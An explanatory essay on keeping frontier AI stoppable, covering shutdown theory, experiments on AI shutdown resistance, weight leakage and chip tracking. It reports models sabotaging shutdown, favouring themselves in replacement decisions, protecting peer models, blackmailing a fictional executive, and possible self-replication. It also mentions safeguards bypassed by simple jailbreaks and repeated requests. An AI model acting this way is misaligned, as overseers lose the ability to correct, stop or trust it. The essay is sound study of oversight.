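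While the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a system's safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally they would write a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. Training would then stop by default unless someone could justify continuing, so a missed alarm would matter less. OpenAI calls rigorous safety cases an aspiration, and admits that AI systems become harder to analyse with each new level of capability. A company could also use a weak safety case to make continuing look justified.

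Anthropic delayed the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without an incident prompting it. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

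The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The figure is so small largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei may still be right that six weeks is a serious sacrifice, since a company can fall behind its competitors without much changing when someone first develops dangerous capabilities. The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which was to make the next model safer and harder to steal.

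Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more, because it would apply to every new model and would slow the process by which AI speeds up its own development. If Anthropic kept the rule throughout a period of very rapid progress, it would delay AI able to do the work of the best AI researchers by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The group would prefer an even longer wait.

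The wait gives Anthropic a regular chance to find problems in a new model before other work depends on it. It doesn't determine what the company would do about a problem it couldn't fix. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a general pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not say what evidence would change the company's view, and nine months before the essay, Anthropic had dropped its earlier, more specific promise to pause.

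## Whether an AI system will accept being stopped

An AI agent might resist being shut down if it learns of the plan and has some control over the computers involved. If it obstructs one in five attempts to stop it, the reliability of 0.66 in the running example falls to about 0.52, and deploying at once becomes slightly worse than waiting for evidence, even when a rollback costs only 10.

### Why a system might avoid shutdown

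Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so an AI system can have a reason to avoid shutdown without fearing death. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version of this argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thornley contrasts such a system with MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. MuZero has no information about its own off switch and no means of interfering with it, so only people determine whether it stops. An agent that browses the web and runs code may have both the information and the means.

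The argument shows that a system has an incentive to resist being stopped, but not how strong that incentive is. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a system can have several goals, and if one of them is to respect its users' wishes, resisting their orders would set that goal back. The argument also doesn't show that a system would resist when carrying on would cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would ruin many of its goals too.

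Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár offer a more formal argument. They assume that a trained system is equally likely to have any goal that fits its training. In an unfamiliar situation there may be many ways to carry on and only one way to stop, so most of those goals are better served by carrying on. Thorstad replies that modern models do not learn this way. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never come across one. That seems right for ordinary requests, but it is less reassuring if training includes few examples of shutdown.

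### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a system does better by leaving its off switch alone. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action, which it can take immediately without consulting the person. It can also switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or press the switch.

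Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which it is, but the robot doesn't.

acting = (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2

switching off = 0

deferring to a faultless person = (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

Deferring is best because the person blocks the action only when it would do harm. The robot gains 4 from the person's knowledge, just as a decision-maker gains from waiting for news.

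People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, they sometimes block a good action and sometimes allow a bad one:

deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε.

Deferring is worth more than 2 only if ε is below 0.4. If the person pressed the switch at random, ε would be 0.5 and deferring to them would be worth 1.

The same calculation works for any level of confidence. If the robot assigns a probability p above one half to the action being good, it gains 10 × (1 − p − ε) by deferring instead of acting. It should therefore defer only to someone who makes mistakes less often than it would by acting. If waiting for an answer causes a loss of c, the gain falls by c.

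| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Defers if the person's error rate is below | The same, if delay costs 0.5 | The same, if delay costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 35% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | never defers |
| 99% | 1% | never defers | never defers |
| 100% | never gains by deferring | never defers | never defers |

A robot that is certain about what people want gains nothing by asking them, and does worse if they make mistakes. Sometimes it should act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a system that is certain and wrong would also act without asking, for the same reason.

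When a rival is about to release a product, a company loses more with every hour that its agent spends waiting for approval. An agent that faithfully weighs its employer's losses may therefore bypass human approval sooner in a race, even though its goals have not changed.

Designers could make the robot less confident, but an underconfident robot does less useful work, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes particular patterns of belief and human error, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to all such patterns. Using a different method, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that when people make mistakes, a system will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

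Uncertainty alone isn't enough, though. In this game, the robot can learn only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself. The robot can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a system whose designers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether stimulants or opiates work better, and investigate, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

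### Paying a system to be indifferent

Soares and colleagues call a system *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists correction. Such a system should let its programmers change it or turn it off, and it should not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the failure, and preserve the programmers' control when it modifies itself or builds other systems. Soares and colleagues studied a shutdown button as a simple test case and could not find a design that met all their requirements.

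Rewarding a system for shutting down when someone presses a button leaves it with no incentive to influence the button only if the reward exactly equals what it expects to earn by continuing. Suppose it expects to earn 10 points by finishing its work. If shutting down earns 3, it gains 7 by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down earns 15, it gains 5 by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. The reward would also have to change whenever the system's expected earnings do.

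Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a way to keep the two sides equal. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the system's score after someone presses the button is

shutdown score + (expected work score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if someone presses).

The term in brackets compensates the system for the score it would have earned by continuing. The system therefore expects the same total score whether or not it is shut down, so it won't use any resources to prevent or cause its own shutdown. It still shuts down properly when someone presses the button, because its actions from then on affect only the shutdown score.

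Unfortunately, a system that is compensated for being shut down won't make any effort to keep the shutdown button working either. Soares and colleagues imagine such a system running a building project and writing software for the heavy machinery. If making the machines obey a shutdown command would take a little longer, the system leaves that feature out. This lowers the score it would get if shut down, but the compensation makes up the difference.

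The formula also rewards a system for arranging to be stopped whenever it has bad luck. Suppose the system will score 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a device that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected work score "if nobody presses" rises to 10, and the compensation rises with it. The system therefore builds the device, although the device has no effect on the coin. A more powerful system might similarly arrange to do damage whenever its plans went badly, so that people would shut it down.

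Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might stop the gambling. They expected the system's neglect of the button to be harder to fix, because it follows from the compensation itself. They also noted that shutdown is hard to define for a system in the middle of a job. For example, halting every crane on a building site at once could endanger the people below.

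### Learning without learning to avoid interruptions

A system that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions simply because they lower its rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and brings it indoors. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, which its owners did not want.

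Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. A robot using a method called Sarsa values each action partly by what it actually did next, including anything people forced it to do, so interruptions lower its estimates. A robot using Q-learning values each action as if the best available action will follow, whatever actually happens. Orseau and Armstrong proved that interruptions do not distort what a Q-learning robot eventually learns, as long as it can still explore enough. A small change gives Sarsa the same property.

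This guarantee is real but narrow. It assumes that the designers have chosen the right rewards. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether it could cover *policy-search* methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers mostly use these methods when they train language models with rewards. A safely interruptible robot also behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so if its owners stop it at two o'clock every morning, it will not prepare by putting down what it is carrying. Orseau and Armstrong thought planned interruptions might need a completely different solution.

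### Having no preference about when to stop

Thornley proved that the difficulty extends far beyond any one scoring formula. Under fairly mild assumptions about an agent's preferences, an agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent shutdown, and one that prefers to be off will try to cause it. An agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

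The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent a shutdown. Suppose an agent would lose 100 points if it were shut down ten steps from now. If it discounts the future by half at each step, it will give up only about 0.1 points now to prevent the shutdown. At a discount of 10% a step it will give up about 35, and at 1% about 90. Patience also makes an agent good at long projects, and developers are keen to sell agents that can do them.

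Thornley suggests solving this by giving the agent *incomplete preferences*, so that it compares outcomes only when it runs for the same length of time in each. If an agent is merely indifferent between earning 5 points in a one-hour run and 5 points in a two-hour run, it will choose the longer run once that run earns 6 points. An agent with a *preferential gap* between the two runs still has no preference when one of them improves, so it has no reason to give up points to make its run longer or shorter.

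Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small agents along these lines. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could extend the game by moving onto a particular square. Cullen and colleagues reduced an agent's reward when it kept choosing games of the same length. They measured *usefulness* as the share of available coins an agent collected in the time it had, and *neutrality* by how evenly it spread its choices over the possible lengths. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one nine times in ten, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

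Thorstad objects that an agent can perform much worse if it is neutral about how long it runs. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or ten in a long one. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects ten. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5.5, yet it still gets the top score for usefulness because it collects every coin available in whatever time it has. The loss can be arbitrarily large. A company could avoid some of it by deciding how long the agent runs, but it would then be paying people to make decisions that a less neutral agent could make alone, which a company in a race may not want to do.

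Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorems describe the case that matters, because they concern what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request carries information, since people who urgently want a system off probably have a reason, and an agent that cares about their wishes would take the request into account. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it on command. The comparison is fair if training has produced an agent that cares about such requests, but Thornley was looking for a design that would work even if training had failed to produce one.

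### A system that wants to be off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes making shutdown an AI system's main goal and useful work its second choice. The developer puts the system inside two *sandboxes*, or closed computing environments, one within the other. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, and an off button is just outside it. While the system cannot escape the inner sandbox, it does the work people give it. If it becomes capable enough to be worrying, it escapes, presses the button and stops.

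Goldstein and Robinson make a similar proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) and describe the arrangement as a tripwire. The arrangement is attractive because it doesn't depend on people, who, as Conitzer points out, may misjudge the danger or be tempted to keep a profitable system running.

The obvious worry is that the system might get itself shut down in unintended ways. Soares and colleagues had already warned that it might manipulate people into doing it, though Goldstein and Robinson consider this less serious than it sounds. Conitzer adds that it might first create other systems to make sure it stays off, or delay its shutdown while it prepares a more reliable plan. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains that a learning system can come to value the steps towards a goal for their own sake. Such a system could keep taking steps towards shutdown without ever shutting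 down.

Competition also threatens this design. If the system presses its button, the developer can either study what happened or strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the system back on. Conitzer fears an arms race in which developers keep strengthening the sandbox and restarting their systems until the systems inside are already dangerous. These developers would resemble the project teams that Adner and Levinthal studied, which always had a reason to try again.

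### What current models do

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published the best-known experiment on shutdown. According to Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer more problems.

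OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when they had no instruction to allow it. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction added that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the message said the shutdown instruction took priority over "literally any other" instruction.

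*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that the full study covered more than 100,000 trials, and that some models resisted shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an instruction to allow it. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was in the *system prompt* (a developer's standing instructions to a model) than when it came from the user. This is awkward for developers, who would naturally put a permanent rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

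Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version.

| What the researchers told the model | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
| That shutdown took priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after its deletion | 100% |
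| To shut down, but only after it had finished the task | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates Gemini's resistance, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in its answers early. The clearest instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small independent replication from December 2025. In Palisade's version of the test, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23% in Palisade's much larger sample. It never resisted when given instructions like Google DeepMind's.

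Google DeepMind concluded that the models were trying to follow conflicting instructions. Threatening them with deletion made no difference, though it should have provoked any desire to survive. Gemini's written reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle. It did so in a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply. Gemini failed less often after researchers told it to allow shutdown, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of those remaining failures.

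A critic replied in the comments that this is how the coffee argument works. On this view, a model that obstructs its shutdown to finish the maths is treating survival as a means to an end, and the effect of clear instructions shows only that the model gives instructions more weight. A defender of the study answered that reasoning about one task is not evidence of a general tendency to avoid shutdown. The defender seems right about what the experiment can show, but the critic has the stronger practical argument, because almost every real shutdown interrupts a task. Someone who has to stop an agent in an emergency may be relying on instructions that a colleague wrote months earlier without considering shutdown.

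A perfect test score also doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model shows no resistance in 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as 0.3%, and after 100 runs it could be 3%. Thorstad adds that Palisade's task involved no significant harm, and that much of the persistent resistance came from a single model. However, all these models are now at least a generation old, and a result for o3 is weak evidence about its successors.

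Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided the conflict between instructions by asking models for advice. They gave 23 models 1,000 decisions about whether to replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model considered every decision twice with identical figures, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often it favoured itself both times.

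Thirteen of the models did so in more than 40% of cases. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 20%, but its successor GPT-5.2 scored 61%, so newer models are not reliably better. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two percentage points better. When playing the model in use, models often invented switching costs that they dismissed when playing the replacement. More time to reason reduced the bias, with one small OpenAI model dropping from 70% to 38%.

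"Self-preservation" may be too strong a name for this. A model may simply take its assigned role as a request to argue for that side, and a lawyer who argues for whichever client hires them would also get a high score. Either way, a company deciding whether to roll back a model should not ask that model for advice.

Relying on a different model may not be safe either. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown, and that all seven acted to protect the other model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a later version of the study, covers eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with rates of up to 99%. The models protected cooperative peers more, and resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present. If developers use AI to monitor AI, the monitor might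 therefore fail to report the system it is supposed to help stop.

AI systems can also resist being stopped by putting pressure on people. *The Law of Stop* recounts an Anthropic experiment in which leading models worked for a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to decommission them. They blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of runs. The scenario was artificial, but a person who decides whether to shut a system down is part of the stopping mechanism, and a system that can influence that person can avoid shutdown without tampering with the controls.

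*The Law of Stop* also points out that a model can only produce output, so its resistance has no effect until some program acts on that output. In Palisade's test, the shutdown mechanism was within the model's reach. A developer can put it out of reach by controlling the program, as OpenAI does with the central system that stops sending output to a halted job. The developer then doesn't need the model's consent, provided the model runs only on computers the developer controls and cannot persuade anyone to leave it on.

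## Copies that the developer cannot reach

A developer can shut off a model running on computers it controls, but it can do nothing about a copy of the weights on someone else's machines. Running a frontier model takes only a few chips, compared with the tens of thousands needed to train it. A one-gigabit internet connection can transfer a terabyte of weights, the product of months of training, in a little over two hours.

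### How copies get out

Publishing the weights gives up the most control. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, control access, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. Publication permanently ends all of these options. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, share copies and run the model without monitoring. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

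If a thief keeps stolen weights secret, the developer won't know that it has lost the ability to withdraw the model. The developer could discover a danger, delete all its own copies and tell the government that the model no longer exists, while a foreign intelligence service was still running it.

A developer can also license weights privately to customers who want to run the model in their own data centres. It knows who these customers are, and its contract can require them to delete the model on request. But every customer is another possible source of a leak. If each of 50 customers has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 39%, compared with about 5% for five customers.

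An AI system might also copy itself. Barnett describes future systems that could obtain computing power, move their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down, an ability known as *autonomous replication and adaptation*. Such a system could replace the copies that authorities delete. If they deleted 80% of the copies each week, the total would stay the same if each surviving copy made four more. Not every system with this ability would be dangerous, but Barnett thinks even shutting down the global internet might not be enough to stop a dangerous one.

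### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Inspectors who watch a developer erase a hard drive still don't know whether other drives hold the same file, whereas those who watch workers cut up a missile know that there is one missile fewer.

Keeping tamper-proof records throughout training would help, but Barnett explains that they would not prove that no copies were made, because someone might extract the weights through a *side-channel attack*, which works out a chip's secrets from physical traces such as its power use. The developer is better placed to do this than any outsider because it has the chips. Surveillance that begins after training can't rule out earlier copying.

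Having many copies makes the problem worse. If a developer made 1,000 copies during training and inspectors are 99.9% sure, independently, that each one is gone, the chance that all are gone is only 37%. That figure covers only the copies the inspectors know about. Barnett concludes that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments should at least monitor what its developer runs and watch for weights leaving the premises. An agreement to delete models would therefore need inspectors in place before training starts.

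### The time budget

Since nobody can recall published weights, governments and companies have to act before publication. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model and reaches open weights L months later. Then

time to detect the danger + time to decide + time to act < L.

Acting could mean putting a rule on publication into force, or repairing the software that the capability threatens. If L is four months, and people take one month to recognise the danger and two to agree on a response, they have one month left to carry it out. A delay like the one before the Australian government heard of the Medicare breach would use up most of the four months before anyone had discussed what to do.

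For example, in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that also has strong cyberattack abilities. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders used their head start of four to five months to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

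Finding a vulnerability protects users only once they receive the fix, so defenders have to account for the time delivery takes. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested what an attacker could do during that time by giving GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. For about $1,000 each time, the model worked backwards from the fixes to an attack, and it succeeded against six recent Firefox releases. Just loading the attacker's web page could have exposed the files on a user's computer.

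### How long the lag is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of overall capability. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were published on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that because nobody had published a better open model. The 64-day figure matters more for the time budget, which runs out when the weights are published.

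The reported lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between closed models from March (157) and April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI counted from those models to October, but the lag is only four to five months if counted to GLM-5.3's release in August.

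The two estimates therefore differ partly because of their dates. Epoch AI also published its figure before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available. The rest of the difference may reflect what the indexes measure, but open models don't always lag further behind in hacking than in other skills. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from the previous December overall, but one from February in cybersecurity.

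| Open-weight model | Ability compared | Lag when released | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 2 months | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 | Overall | 3 months | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | Overall | 6 months | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 5 months | Mantell and Stewart |

The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. The true gap in ability may therefore be wider than the figures in the table. Planning around the longer figures would still be risky, because a single developer that publishes early can end the window for everyone.

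Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability two months before releasing the model has two more months to respond than the public, and governments get that extra time only if the developer tells them.

Once a model's weights are out, more people can use them as costs fall. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Costs fall fastest just after a capability appears, by 66% a quarter, and two years later they fall by 32% a quarter. Test scores are an imperfect guide to real work, and the cheapest way to reach a score is often a newer model rather than the original one.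 But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. If that remains true, a government that misses the first deadline can't rely for long on monitoring large clusters of chips.

### What buys more time

Keeping a model on the developer's own servers is the measure with the best evidence behind it. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's protected models. A company's tests of a rival's product against its own deserve some suspicion, but AISI had a similar experience with other open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI got around the refusal by asking again a few times. But keeping models on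 servers protects only those models, and Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

Developers of open models have begun to release in stages. Axios reported that Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. Abdullahi writes in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company delayed publishing the weights to finish its safety work. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, offered K3.1 Pro through its own service from October 24 and published the weights 11 days later. A developer can still change its mind before it publishes the weights, so staging helps if bad news can lead it to cancel publication. But Moonshot had announced the publication date in advance, which makes cancelling less likely, and Z.ai's delay did not produce safeguards that could withstand simple attacks.

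One simple way to guard model weights against theft is to limit how much data can leave the developer's network. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to remove a terabyte, and staff would have time to notice. Compression would shorten this, and the limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a hard drive. Outsiders have little evidence of how well any developer's security works, because a successful thief has no reason to announce the theft.

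*Tamper-resistant training* is meant to make a model safe even in the hands of someone who has its weights. AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily reverse ordinary training to refuse harmful requests. A more thorough approach is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's attempt to do this. The company found that its model was getting better at hacking as a side effect of broader training, so it removed security-related data from two stages of that training. It then tested whether two versions of the model could build working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each flaw. The version for publication succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on all the data.

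The failure rate doubled, but a model that succeeds four times in five is still a capable hacking tool. Moonshot ran the test itself, and comparing two finished versions doesn't show how much it would cost someone to restore the missing knowledge by training the model further. AISI believes that no current method guarantees safety, though several together could reduce the risk.

### The case for publishing weights

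Open weights can't be recalled once released, which makes them dangerous but is also one of their main attractions. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep patients' records in the building, and nobody else can change or withdraw the model it relies on. When the American order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's two newest models, customers in other countries had done nothing wrong and had no say. If they had been using downloaded weights, they could have carried on without interruption. People who distrust either the large AI companies or the governments that control them have good reason to want models that neither can switch off.

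Open weights also help researchers who do not work for the developer, because some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to a model's internal numbers. Competition lowers prices. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, hacking tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both always solved cost $0.28 each with DeepSeek and $12.50 each with Claude. More competitors also mean more pressure to release early, if Qi's model of the race is right.

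*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) argues that people exaggerated the cyber risks of open models. Lambert had written earlier in the autumn that if Mythos had become an open model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden collapse. His evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A rush of newly disclosed critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it. He notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, since a criminal with the Firefox exploit would still have to lure people to the right web page.

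His argument is reasonable for cyberattacks, because defenders can respond by repairing software, often with help from the same open models. It is weaker for harms that an update can't repair, such as help with making a biological weapon. A month without incident is also a short time to judge a model that will remain available forever.

The extra benefits needed to justify publishing a model's weights depend on the chance of harm. In the running example, publishing the weights is worth 20, the same as deploying with no rollback. Keeping the system on the developer's servers, with a rollback that loses 10 in value and works 66% of the time, is worth 29.9. Publication would therefore need about 10 in extra benefits to be the better choice. If the chance of harm were 3% instead of 30%, about 1 would be enough. The case for openness is strong for most models, because they can do little damage.

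Publishing a model's weights also takes away very little of anyone's ability to reverse course if a model at least as dangerous is already available for download. Moonshot defends K3.1 Pro on different grounds, saying that it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the developers of those closed models can still withdraw them. The most capable open model is a better comparison, because the first developer to publish weights with a new dangerous ability removes the option of withdrawing that ability, which every later publisher would otherwise have had to consider.

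## Using control of chips to stop many actors

A government that wants to stop many AI developers at once has a better chance of finding their chips than their models, data or ideas. A developer needs thousands of the most advanced chips to train a frontier model, and only a few factories make them. Chips also can't be copied like a model's weights, which anyone who has them can copy in a few hours.

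A developer would need about 29,000 chips to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, if each chip carried out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice. With their servers and cooling, the chips would use about 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes, so the electricity company would know about them.

The manufacturers are easy to find too. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. Barnett adds that the special memory in AI chips and the machines that print their circuits come from a handful of suppliers. Relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power.

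### Finding the chips

A *chip registry* records who owns each advanced chip and where it should be. The manufacturer enters the serial number when it sells the chip, and each later owner reports any sale, move or breakdown. Inspectors can check the record by sampling. If a data centre should hold 10,000 chips and 500 have gone missing, an inspector who looks for 60 randomly chosen chips has about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. If only ten are missing, the chance is about 6%, so small thefts will often go unnoticed.

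*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the technical readiness of 35 measures that a halt might use. Tracking chip shipments and periodic inspections received the highest of three grades, which means that no technological hurdles remain. But a chip registry works best for new chips, because those that manufacturers have already sold are considerably harder to trace.

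*Location verification* checks where a chip is without sending an inspector. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version that relies on timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, or "ping", the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2.

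If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 30 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, and the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that an unusually slow reply would look suspicious.

A skilled attacker might still extract the chip's secret identification key and install it in another device that stays in Singapore. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, so it cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. It also cannot show who is using a chip over the internet.

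*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and expects the checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it. CSET favours pings backed by physical inspections, with an independent organisation running the servers.

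In 2025, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis gave location tracking through chip hardware a low grade. That grade now looks too low for the simpler versions. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement. Barnett wants a much stronger version, in which the chip won't work unless it proves its location, and the owner cannot turn the check off.

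### Controlling what the chips do

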